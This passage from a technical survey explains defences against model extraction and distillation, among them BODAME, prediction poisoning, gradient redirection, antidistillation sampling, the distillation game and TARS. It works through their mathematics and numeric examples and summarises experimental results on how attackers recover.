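This failure can be serious. In the example with three inputs, the attacker's best fit to the true answers is exactly right, so the gradient at the true model is zero. Yet the defender could do unlimited damage by raising the answer to input 3. A small random change to the starting point would solve the problem, because the gradient is zero only at the true model and points away from it nearby.

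### Staying within the budget

BODAME-SGD/SGA is the algorithm that Mori and colleagues use for the unrolled problem. The attacker uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the defender uses stochastic gradient ascent (SGA). Each round has four steps:

1. Simulate the attacker's $T$ training steps from $w_0$, updating $Z$ along the way.
2. Compute the hypergradient of the damage on a batch of objective points.
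3. Add the gradient of a barrier term, $\lambda_c\log(\varepsilon-L_c(\theta))$, where $L_c$ is the average fidelity loss over all the constraint points.
4. Move the surrogate in the resulting direction. If the fidelity loss reaches the budget, halve the step and try again.

The barrier term falls towards minus infinity as the fidelity loss approaches the budget, which pushes the surrogate away from it. The halving, called backtracking, rejects any step that would still exceed the budget. Mori and colleagues use every constraint point in each round, because a surrogate might stay within the budget on a random batch but exceed it on the full sample.

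We can follow two rounds in the one-slope example with a one-step attacker. Let the defender's step size be 0.3 and the barrier's weight $\lambda_c$ be 0.1. At the true slope of 2, the derivative of the damage is $-1$ and the barrier is flat, so the surrogate moves to 1.7, with a fidelity loss of 0.09. At 1.7, the damage contributes $-1.15$ to the derivative and the barrier contributes $+0.375$. A full step would lead to 1.47 and a loss of 0.28, which is over the budget. Half a step leads to 1.58 and a loss of 0.17, which the algorithm accepts.

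The barrier also makes the defence weaker than it could be. With a weight of 0.1, the damage plus the barrier term is highest at a slope of about 1.58, where the surrogate uses only 0.18 of its budget of 0.25 and does damage of 1.47 instead of 1.5625. Mori and colleagues suggest optionally reducing the weight towards zero during the search. Even then, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, so the guarantee from the kernel case no longer holds.

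### Digits the honest users never send

Mori and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Both players used the same small convolutional architecture. Before the extraction, the defender trained the true model on 29,399 images, and the attacker trained the clone for five passes through 12,600 images. Both sets included all ten digits. During the extraction, both players adjusted only the final layers. The attacker took 15 steps with 64 images each, and the defender also took 15 steps, each of which required a new simulation of the attacker.

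Honest users always sent the digits 0, 1 and 2. The attacker sent the same digits in one setting, 1, 2 and 3 in another, and 7, 8 and 9 in a third. In the third setting, the defence lowered the clone's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and hardly affected the surrogate's.

This extraction is unusual because the clone had already learned to recognise 0, 1 and 2 before the attacker sent any queries. The test therefore shows mainly that a surrogate can make a clone worse at a task it has already learned. An attacker with labelled images of those digits could test the finished clone on them and would probably notice a loss of 20 points.

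The fidelity budget in this experiment was a squared error of 1.0, which is hard to relate to the quality of the service. If the outputs are probabilities and the loss sums the squared differences over the ten classes, a confident wrong answer has a squared error of 2. A budget of 1 would allow half of all answers to honest users to be confidently wrong. The surrogate's high accuracy shows that this did not happen, but the constraint alone may not have prevented it.

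### The cost of a longer simulation

The matrix $Z$ has one row for each of the clone's parameters and one column for each of the surrogate's. If the final layers each have 128 inputs and ten outputs, they have 1,290 parameters each, and $Z$ has about 1.7 million entries, which is easy to store. If the defender and the attacker each adjusted a million parameters, $Z$ would have a trillion entries and take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

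*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares this forward method with a reverse one for tuning training settings such as the learning rate, where the same derivatives arise. The reverse method runs the whole training, then works backwards from the last step. It carries a single vector with one entry per clone parameter, so it never forms $Z$, but it has to store the clone's parameters at every step. The forward method is efficient when the leader controls only a few numbers. A BODAME defender usually controls many, so the reverse method would suit a large surrogate better, although Mori and colleagues use the forward one.

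| Method, for a million parameters each and 1,000 steps | Approximate storage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, storing $Z$ | 4 TB | About a million derivative calculations per step |
| Reverse, storing every step | 4 GB | One backward pass |
| Reverse, with checkpoints | 0.25 GB | The training once more |
| Reverse, with REPLAY | 0.08 GB | The training about ten times more |

The last two rows save memory by storing only some of the steps and recomputing the others. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that with evenly spaced checkpoints, memory use grows only with the square root of the number of steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea repeatedly within each segment between checkpoints, in an algorithm called REPLAY. Its memory use grows with the logarithm of the number of steps,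 and it can compute exact gradients through thousands of steps for models with billions of parameters. The training has to be exactly repeatable, with the same batches in the same order. A BODAME defender can arrange this in the simulation, because the defender is supposed to know the batches anyway.

Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact gradients through ordinary training were often infinite or unhelpful, because the result of training changes too abruptly with its inputs. They therefore modified the training procedure to make the result vary more smoothly. They then used the gradients to poison training data, which cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91 per cent. A defender can smooth the simulated attacker's training in the same way but cannot control how the real attacker trains.

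The derivative can also converge more slowly than the clone. In the one-slope example, both errors halve with each step, but *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that the derivative's error may grow before it shrinks. If each step multiplies the clone's distance from its solution by at most $\rho$, the paper's bound on the derivative's error after $k$ steps contains a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$. For $\rho=0.9$, this factor rises from 1 to about 3.9 after nine or ten steps, then declines. The term vanishes for a linear clone with a squared loss, because the surrogate changes only the target of each step, not the shape of the loss. It generally does not vanish for a neural network, which also may not approach the single solution that the theorem assumes.

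Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the derivative, which also saves memory. In the one-slope example with long training, counting only the last $s$ steps gives a derivative of $1-0.5^s$ instead of 1, so five steps bring it within about 3 per cent. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) cites a similar exponential bound for strongly convex losses, but warns of a significant bias when memory allows only a few steps in a large problem. Leaving out the early steps is useful only to a defender who uses $T$ steps as a substitute for longer training, because the full $T$-step derivative is already exact if the attacker takes $T$ steps.

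If the attacker trains to convergence, the defender can also differentiate the condition that the final clone satisfies, $w=\Phi(w,\theta)$, instead of differentiating through the training steps. In the one-slope example this gives $0.5/(1-0.5)=1$, the correct limit. The method needs little memory, but it cannot account for early stopping or the attacker's starting point.

### One step for each answer

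Even a short simulation may take too much computation for a provider with millions of queries. Two defences for image classifiers avoid the simulation by considering only a single training step, separately for each query. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) proposed one of them before BODAME. In this defence, the provider keeps the true model and alters the model's answers as it returns them, so the surrogate has no trained parameters of its own.

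Let $y$ be the true model's probabilities for the $K$ classes, and let $\tilde y$ be the altered ones. An attacker who trains with the cross-entropy moves the clone's parameters in the direction

$$G^\top\tilde y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde y_k\,\nabla_w\log h_w(x)_k .$$

Each class has a direction that makes the clone more confident in it, and the step is a weighted sum of these directions. The provider chooses the weights. Orekondy and colleagues choose them to turn the step as far as possible from the one that the true answer would cause:

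$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|}\right\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\tilde y_k=1,\quad \|\tilde y-y\|\le\varepsilon .$$

An optional constraint keeps the most probable class the same. Since the provider doesn't know the attacker's parameters, it computes $G$ from a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a stand-in with random, untrained parameters.

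The objective is zero at the true answer and generally rises in every direction from it, so gradient methods struggle for much the same reason as in BODAME. Orekondy and colleagues instead try each of the $K$ answers that put all the probability on one class, and pick the one that turns the step furthest. They then move from the true answer towards the chosen one until they have used up the budget.

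They tested the defence on six image classifiers against four attacks with 50,000 queries each. On MNIST, the defence reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets clone from 99.1 to 69.8 per cent while lowering the service's own accuracy by less than one point. For a classifier of 200 bird species, it reduced the clone's accuracy from 65.1 to 41.9 per cent while lowering the service's by two points. Altering the answers in a random direction worked much less well, so the gradient information matters. Attackers did best by keeping only the most probable class, but on CIFAR-10 the defence still reduced the clone's accuracy by nine points.

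The defence changes each training step only modestly. In one test, Orekondy and colleagues gave the defender exact knowledge of a CIFAR-10 attacker's parameters. With the sum of absolute changes to the returned probabilities limited to 1, which allows half of the probability to move, the attacker's step turned by 25 degrees on average. A step turned by that angle still moves about 91 per cent as far in the original direction. The average exceeded 90 degrees only when the defender's answers were unrestricted. The damage to the clones therefore has to come from small deflections that add up over many steps, but the objective does not ensure that they do.

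### Steering every step the same way

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, address this with a method called gradient redirection. The defender picks a target direction $z$ in the space of the clone's parameters and pushes each step towards it:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\langle G^\top\tilde y,z\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\tilde y_k=1,\quad \sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|\le\varepsilon .$$

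The objective is linear in $\tilde y$, so each class has a fixed value, the corresponding entry of $Gz$. Moving probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest solves the problem exactly. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the values are $-1$, 0.5 and 2, and the budget is 0.4. The provider moves 0.2 from the first class to the third and returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The objective rises from $-0.4$ to 0.2, and the most probable class stays the same.

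Computing $G$ directly would take one backward pass per class through the stand-in. Mazeika and colleagues need only the product $Gz$, which they obtain by differentiating the gradient calculation. This adds about as much computation as three forward passes. For the classifier of 200 bird species, producing an altered answer takes 0.42 seconds, compared with 2.66 seconds for prediction poisoning.

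Mazeika and colleagues use the same target for every query, a vector of ones, which pushes all the clone's parameters upwards. This direction is not especially harmful, but the pushes accumulate across queries. If the target were instead the opposite of each query's honest step, the pushes for two queries could point in opposite directions and cancel, as the errors at inputs 2 and 3 did in the earlier example. The shared target worked substantially better in their tests.

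They also train the stand-in on the attacker's own queries, labelled by the true model, and stop after ten passes. This worked better than an untrained stand-in. They suggest that training stand-ins on the defender's data led earlier researchers to the opposite conclusion. Training on the attacker's queries is less realistic, though, because the defender again needs to know them, as in BODAME.

The table shows the error rates of CIFAR-10 clones when the attacker's images came from similar classes. Without a defence, the error rate was 9.0 per cent.

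| Increase in the service's error | Clone's error, random changes | Clone's error, prediction poisoning | Clone's error, gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.8% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| 2 points | 10.3% | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| 5 points | 10.6% | 22.6% | 23.4% |

Gradient redirection raises the clone's error by more than seven points for one point of extra error in the service. The attacker's queries resemble honest ones, so Theorem 1 allows this gap only because the clone doesn't copy the service's answers exactly. On the bird classifier, however, a defence that detects unusual queries did more damage to the clone when the service's error rose by two or five points.

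The comparison is less favourable if honest users need the probabilities. Changing each answer by 0.1 on average raised the clone's error only from 9.0 to 9.5 per cent. The error reached 15.5 per cent when the average change was 0.5, which moves a quarter of the probability in a typical answer.

Both methods keep a hard limit on the loss of fidelity but apply it to each answer instead of the average. This protects individual users better, because no one receives an answer more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth. Under BODAME's constraint, the surrogate can give one user in a hundred a terrible answer if the rest are accurate. However, a limit on each answer doesn't stop the most probable class from changing unless the provider adds a constraint against it. For example, a change of 0.2 can turn probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 into 0.4 and 0.5.

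Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection treat every query as potentially honest, so their stricter limit also applies to answers on unusual inputs. This removes the defender's main advantage in Theorem 2. Neither objective includes BODAME's measure of damage, which is the clone's error on honest inputs, so a defence can solve the single-step problem exactly and still do little harm to the finished clone.

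### One step on a proxy student

Antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models, also uses a single training step but measures its effect on the student's ability. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks the next one at random according to these probabilities. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change the probabilities so that the teacher favours tokens that would make a student worse.

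Let $f(v\mid x)$ be the teacher's probability for the next token $v$ after the text $x$. A proxy student with parameters $w$ and probabilities $h_w(v\mid x)$ stands in for the real one. The defender also chooses a loss $\ell(w)$ that measures how badly the proxy performs on a task, such as a set of mathematics problems with solutions. If the proxy trains on the token $v$ for one gradient step of size $\eta$, its parameters become

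$$w^+=w+\eta\,\nabla_w\log h_w(v\mid x),$$

and its loss on the task changes by $\Delta(v\mid x)=\ell(w^+)-\ell(w)$. A positive value means that the token is harmful to learn from. The teacher then samples from the altered distribution

$$g(v\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\log f(v\mid x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(v\mid x)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The temperature $\tau$ is a standard setting that makes unlikely tokens more common as it rises.

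Computing $\Delta$ this way is impractical. The vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens, and each would require its own gradient step and a new evaluation of the task, for every token that the teacher writes. Savani and colleagues remove this cost in two stages. They first divide $\Delta$ by $\eta$, which only rescales $\lambda$, and let the step size go to zero. The chain rule gives

$$\lim_{\eta\to0}\frac{\Delta(v\mid x)}{\eta}=\big\langle\nabla\ell(w),\,\nabla_w\log h_w(v\mid x)\big\rangle .$$

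The gradient $\nabla\ell(w)$ doesn't depend on the token or the text, so the defender can compute it once in advance. The inner product still seems to require a separate gradient for each token. But it is also the rate at which $\log h_w(v\mid x)$ changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction $\nabla\ell(w)$. The defender can estimate this rate from two nearby points:

$$\hat\Delta(v\mid x)=\frac{\log h_{w+\kappa\nabla\ell(w)}(v\mid x)-\log h_w(v\mid x)}{\kappa},$$

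with a small number $\kappa$. Moving along $\nabla\ell(w)$ raises the loss, so $w+\kappa\nabla\ell(w)$ is a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task. The defence favours tokens that this worse copy considers more likely than the original does. One forward pass through each copy gives the values for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives each 0.5, and its worse copy gives them 0.49 and 0.51. With $\kappa=0.01$, the estimates are about $-2.0$ and $+2.0$. If $\lambda=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, the teacher now picks each token about half the time.

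Language models usually run with low numerical precision, so if $\kappa$ is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference between the two copies. If $\kappa$ is too large, the estimate is no longer close to the derivative. Savani and colleagues use $10^{-4}$. Their proxy has 3 billion parameters and their teacher has 7 billion, so the two extra passes nearly double the computation for each token. The relative increase would be much smaller for a large commercial teacher with the same proxy.

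The inner product is the value that gradient redirection would assign to the token if its target were $\nabla\ell(w)$. The two methods differ in how they choose the target and limit the changes. Unlike a vector of ones, which is an arbitrary direction, $\nabla\ell(w)$ is the direction in which the proxy's performance deteriorates fastest. Using $\nabla\ell(w)$ also avoids the zero gradient at the true model, because it is nonzero for a proxy that still has something to learn about the task.

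### A price instead of a budget

Antidistillation sampling has no fidelity budget. At a temperature of 1, its altered distribution is the one that maximises

$$\lambda\sum_v g(v\mid x)\,\Delta(v\mid x)-\sum_v g(v\mid x)\log\frac{g(v\mid x)}{f(v\mid x)} .$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The objective therefore encourages fidelity with a penalty, as in MISLEADER. It does not cap the total departure from the teacher, so the provider has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by testing the altered teacher.

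Savani and colleagues ran such tests with three separate models: a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek's R1 series, the Qwen2.5-3B proxy, and a Llama-3.2-3B student from a different developer than the proxy. They used two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH. The student trained for four passes through the teacher's reasoning traces. For comparison, they raised the temperature of an undefended teacher, which also makes its traces worse to learn from.

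Savani and colleagues then looked for the point at which distillation made the student less accurate than before. At that point, the teacher was still about 70 per cent accurate with antidistillation sampling, but only about 20 per cent accurate with temperature sampling. The effect therefore carried over from the proxy to a student with a different architecture, and from one simulated step to a full training run. For comparison, the researchers also shuffled the values of $\hat\Delta$ among the tokens and flipped their signs at random. They describe this as a strong baseline, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the text in any way.

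The teacher's accuracy for honest users falls quickly as the strength $\lambda$ increases. In Savani and colleagues' published examples, it is 82.0 per cent at $\lambda=0.00248$, 70.8 per cent at 0.00357 and 28.4 per cent at 0.0065, so less than tripling the strength makes the teacher fail most problems.

These accuracies measure only the final answers. At the weakest of the three settings, the trace for a problem about saving for a wallet is readable, apart from a few stray words. At the middle setting, the trace for a problem about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and contains a refusal to help with sales calculations, but the teacher then solves the problem correctly outside the trace. This counts as a success, though the trace is useless to a user who wants to follow the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise found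 traces that switched to another language after a question in English, and argues that tests of such defences should also assess whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

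## Attackers who do not train as the defender assumed

BODAME's defender uses a full description of the attacker's training, and antidistillation sampling uses a proxy student that takes one training step. A real attacker may use a different model, loss or training procedure. Breaking ties against the defender does not account for these differences, because the pessimistic value is the lowest damage among the best fits of one assumed attacker.

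Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, set out the wider problem for language models. They start from the bilevel form of data poisoning, in which the follower minimises one known loss, and replace that follower with a whole class $\mathcal F$ of training procedures:

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal B}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[L(A(T))\big].$$

Here $T$ is the collection of reasoning traces that the teacher releases, $\mathcal B$ is the set of permitted collections, and $L(A(T))$ is the error of the student that procedure $A$ produces from those traces. Hartman and colleagues make the change because distillers process the traces before training on them and the provider may not know what kind of model the student is.

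The two worst cases can differ a lot. In the two-parameter kernel example, an attacker with a penalty of 1 has a single best fit, so the optimistic and pessimistic values are both 0.79. If the class contains attackers with every penalty from 0 to 4, the defender is guaranteed damage of only 0.25, the damage suffered by an attacker with no penalty.

The defender must also exclude some procedures from the class, and any guarantee depends on which ones. A class that contained every procedure would include one that ignores the traces and returns a perfect student, and no defence could work against that.

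### The distillation game

In the min-max game of Allouah and colleagues, the student can change only how much weight each of the teacher's outputs gets in training, which keeps the class of attackers small enough to analyse.

For a prompt $x$, let $f(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the true model gives to the output $y$, and let $g(y\mid x)$ be the surrogate's. Let $r(y\mid x)$ be the share of the training weight that the student gives to $y$. A passive student trains on the outputs as they come, so $r=g$. With $v(x,y)$ for the output's value to the student, the game is

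$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{g}\max_{r}\quad & \mathbb E_x\sum_y r(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,g)\le\rho ,
\end{aligned}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The teacher's fidelity budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the surrogate may depart from the true model, and the student's adaptation budget $\rho$ limits how selective the student can be. With $\rho=0$ the student is passive. However large $\rho$ is, the student cannot give weight to an output that the surrogate never produces. Both players face the same distribution of prompts, so the teacher cannot exploit prompts that only attackers send, as BODAME's defender does in Theorem 2.

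Allouah and colleagues prove that each player's best response to a fixed opponent is an exponential reweighting:

$$r^*(y\mid x)\propto g(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)},\qquad g^*(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)} .$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are as large as the budgets allow. The teacher makes useful outputs rarer, and the student gives them extra weight.

Suppose that a prompt has two equally likely outputs, A with value 1 and B with value 0. The teacher divides A's weight by 3, so the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75. This takes a fidelity budget of

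$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.5}+0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.5}\approx0.131 .$$

The student then multiplies A's weight by 3, which restores equal shares and takes an adaptation budget of

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.75}\approx0.144 .$$

| Teacher | Student | Share of A in training | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | Passive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate | Passive | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surrogate | Adaptive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
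| True model | Adaptive | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last row is the fairer baseline for judging whether the adaptive student has undone the defence. With the same adaptation budget and no defence, this student could have raised A's share to 0.76. The defence therefore reduces A's share by 0.26 for an adaptive student, about as much as for a passive one.

Reweighting also restores only the proportions, not the number of useful examples. About 5,000 of every 10,000 outputs from the true model would be useful, compared with only about 2,500 of every 10,000 from the surrogate. The student therefore has to send twice as many queries to collect the same number of useful examples, and the game has no term for the number of queries.

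### A teacher who expects the student to adapt

The formula for $g^*$ is optimal if the student's weighting stays fixed. A leader in a Stackelberg game would instead expect the student to respond. In an appendix, Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of choices when there are finitely many prompts and outputs. They first show that the highest average value a student can reach against a surrogate $g$ is

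$$\inf_{\eta>0}\ \frac1\eta\Big(\rho+\mathbb E_x\log\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}\Big).$$

If a finite, positive $\eta^*$ attains this minimum at the optimal surrogate, that surrogate also minimises $\mathbb E_x\log\sum_y g(y\mid x)e^{\eta^*v(x,y)}$. The exponential gives more weight to the most valuable outputs than the plain average does.

With two outputs, the teacher can only make A rarer, so planning ahead changes nothing. Now suppose there are three equally likely outputs with values 0, 1 and 2, a fidelity budget of 0.143 and an adaptation budget of 0.34.

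| Teacher's plan | Probabilities of values 0, 1 and 2 | Average value, passive student | Average value, adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Expects a passive student | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Expects an adaptive student | 0.52, 0.36, 0.12 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

The teacher who plans for adaptation takes more probability from the most valuable output and less from the middle one. This helps slightly against an adaptive student and hurts slightly more against a passive one.

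With one prompt, this teacher's problem is convex once $\eta^*$ is known. With many prompts, the objective is an average of logarithms, which is concave, so a search for the global minimum can stop at a local minimum, much as in BODAME's kernel case. Allouah and colleagues use the two simpler best responses in their experiments.

### A cheaper defence

Antidistillation sampling approximates the rule that the formula for $g^*$ gives when an output's value is the amount by which one small training step on that output would reduce the proxy's loss. It is therefore a best response to a student who does not adapt.

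Allouah and colleagues also propose a value that is easier to compute,

$$v(x,y)=\log f(y\mid x)-\log h(y\mid x),$$

where $h$ is the proxy student. An output has a high value if the true model considers it much more likely than the proxy does. Substituting this into the teacher's formula, with $\gamma$ for the strength, gives

$$g(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,h(y\mid x)^{\gamma}.$$

This defence is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' probabilities. Suppose the true model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the proxy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With $\gamma=0.5$, the surrogate gives them 0.62 and 0.38. Calculating this for whole outputs is impractical, so the provider applies the rule one token at a time. This defence takes one pass through the proxy per token, whereas antidistillation sampling takes two.

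The defence moves the service towards a smaller proxy model. At $\gamma=1$ the provider would serve only the proxy. The main tests used $\gamma$ values of 0.65 and 0.75.

### Passive and adaptive students

The tests used the same teacher, proxy and student models as the original tests of antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues set the strength of each defence so that both left the teacher with similar accuracy.

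| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33 |

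On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers a passive student's accuracy by 23 points but an adaptive student's by only 5. The product of experts lowers them by 18 and 7 points respectively. Each defence also lowers the provider's own accuracy by 5 or 6 points, so against an adaptive student, the provider loses about as much accuracy as the student does. The MATH results show the same pattern but vary more between the three runs.

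In the two-output example, a student gained from adapting even without a defence. Here it gained nothing from adapting to undefended traces, presumably because they were all about equally useful. The defences ruin some traces and leave others nearly intact, so an adaptive student can select the more useful ones. In one published pair, the student favours an ordinary worked solution over a trace that repeats the word "raiding".

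Filtering out visibly corrupted traces explains only part of the gap between the passive and adaptive students. In a separate test with new traces, it raised the passive student's accuracy by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against the product of experts. The adaptive student, without the filter, was still 15.7 and 12.7 points ahead. Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what attackers can recover, since their student never sends another query.

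A language model also rated how easily a reader could check each step of a trace. On both benchmarks, it gave high scores to more product-of-experts traces than antidistillation sampling traces. A human's ratings of 30 traces agreed well with the model's.

The choice of proxy also affects the provider. Antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 21 per cent when the proxy was half the size and the strength was unchanged. Retuning the strength restored the teacher's accuracy to 82 per cent, and adaptation then raised the student's accuracy from 40 to 52 per cent. The product of experts kept the teacher at 78 per cent without retuning.

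### Queries, prompts and the interface

The distillation game holds the attacker's data fixed. Libon and colleagues instead ask how the verdict on antidistillation sampling changes with the attacker's access. They describe a threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker can do, by three things:

- the query budget, which is the total number of queries;
- the data budget, which is the number of different prompts the attacker has;
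- the interface, which covers what a user can send, how the provider processes the answer and what it returns.

One threat model limits the attacker's queries and data but not what it does on its own computers, because the provider cannot control that. Earlier tests usually sent each benchmark prompt once, which made the query and data budgets equal. In practice the two have different limits, since good prompts are hard to produce, while the number of queries depends on money, quotas and accounts.

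Libon and colleagues kept the original models and 5,231 GSM8K prompts, and focused on five strengths at which the teacher stayed at least 70 per cent accurate. In the original threat model, when the teacher's accuracy fell by 20 per cent, the student's fell by about 40 per cent.

| What the attacker can do | Effect on the student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Send each prompt once and clean up the text before training | Recovers much of the loss |
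| Send at least twice as many queries as prompts | Recovers almost fully at the three weakest of five strengths |
| Send more queries and use one extra interface feature | Recovers almost fully at all five strengths |

The original threat model already allowed the clean-up in the first row. Distillation helped at all five defence strengths when the attacker used this clean-up. Without it, students trained on strongly defended traces did worse than students with no distillation, which made the traces look useless to an attacker. Some providers offer the feature in the last row and others have withdrawn it, so the same defence could protect one service and not another.

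The number of queries to allow is a matter of judgement. Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the attacker as many queries per prompt as an honest user needs on average to get a correct answer, since a defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to ask again. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.7, this would be $1/0.7$, or about 1.43 queries per prompt. A stronger defence lowers the teacher's accuracy and so raises the attacker's allowance. At the higher strengths, this allowance was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

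BODAME has no room for this effect, because its attacker sends a fixed list of queries.

### Students that keep training

Javaheri and colleagues question a different assumption, that the attacker stops training after distillation. Developers commonly continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In tests, Javaheri and colleagues found that most models improved more from reinforcement learning than from distillation, and that those that received both did best. A capable attacker would therefore probably use both.

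In BODAME's terms, this second stage has its own loss, which does not involve the surrogate. The defence affects only where the second stage starts. Suppose that distillation leaves a clone with a slope of 1.5 when the true slope is 2, and that each later step halves the remaining distance. Two steps then reduce the damage from 0.25 to about 0.016. With a nonconvex loss, a bad start may lead the clone to a worse minimum, so further training may not remove the damage.

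Javaheri and colleagues found examples of both. They applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original level. The table gives the students' average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen student, before reinforcement learning | Qwen student, after | Llama student, before | Llama student, after |
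|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Defended, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Defended, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Defended, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

At its middle strength, the defence lowered the half-billion-parameter Qwen student's score by more than seven points after distillation, but reinforcement learning recovered all of that loss. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, which Javaheri and colleagues attributed to a very bad teacher.

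However, distillation from undefended traces raised this student's score after reinforcement learning by only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no gain to prevent. Minerva Math, one of the harder benchmarks, is more informative because undefended distillation raised final accuracy there from 36.9 to 39.4 per cent. Students trained on traces defended at the two milder strengths kept nearly all of that gain, reaching 39.3 and 39.2 per cent.

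The Llama student, with three billion parameters, gives the opposite result. After reinforcement learning, students distilled from the undefended teacher scored 3.6 points higher than one that had never distilled. With the defence at either strength, they scored two to three points lower than the one that had never distilled. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defended teacher may simply have been a worse teacher, and acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can sometimes work.

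That protection greatly reduced the teacher's performance. Weaker settings, which reduced it by less than 10 per cent, left the Llama student's accuracy after distillation almost unchanged. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even a 10 per cent loss. Their experiments cover only small models and mathematics, so they do not show what would happen to a large student.

### Newer defences

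In 2026, several groups proposed defences that try to keep the traces readable. Hartman and colleagues add detectability to the defender's constraints, because an attacker who recognises altered traces can discard them or ask again. Their method, TARS, deletes sentences from the teacher's finished traces. It finds "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, by measuring how much attention the model pays to each sentence several steps later. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans and self-checks, and keeps the set-up of the problem and the final answer.

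The teacher's accuracy cannot change, because the final answer stays the same. In the tests, students did worse as TARS deleted more sentences. The table compares TARS traces with those from antidistillation sampling (ADS). A language model gave the quality score, judging coherence, fluency and completeness. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and the table gives it relative to undefended traces.

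| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Quality score | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | None | 54.7% | 4.62 | 1 |
| MATH | ADS, weakest setting | 53.8% | 4.44 | 1.02 |
| MATH | ADS, strongest setting | 40.2% | 2.97 | 1.02 |
| MATH | TARS, up to 5 deletions | 54.7% | 4.34 | 1.24 |
| MATH | TARS, up to 30 deletions | 54.7% | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| GSM8K | None | 88.9% | 4.89 | 1 |
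| GSM8K | ADS, weakest setting | 38.6% | 3.04 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K | TARS, up to 5 deletions | 88.9% | 4.68 | 1.65 |
| GSM8K | TARS, up to 15 deletions | 88.9% | 1.73 | 3.26 |

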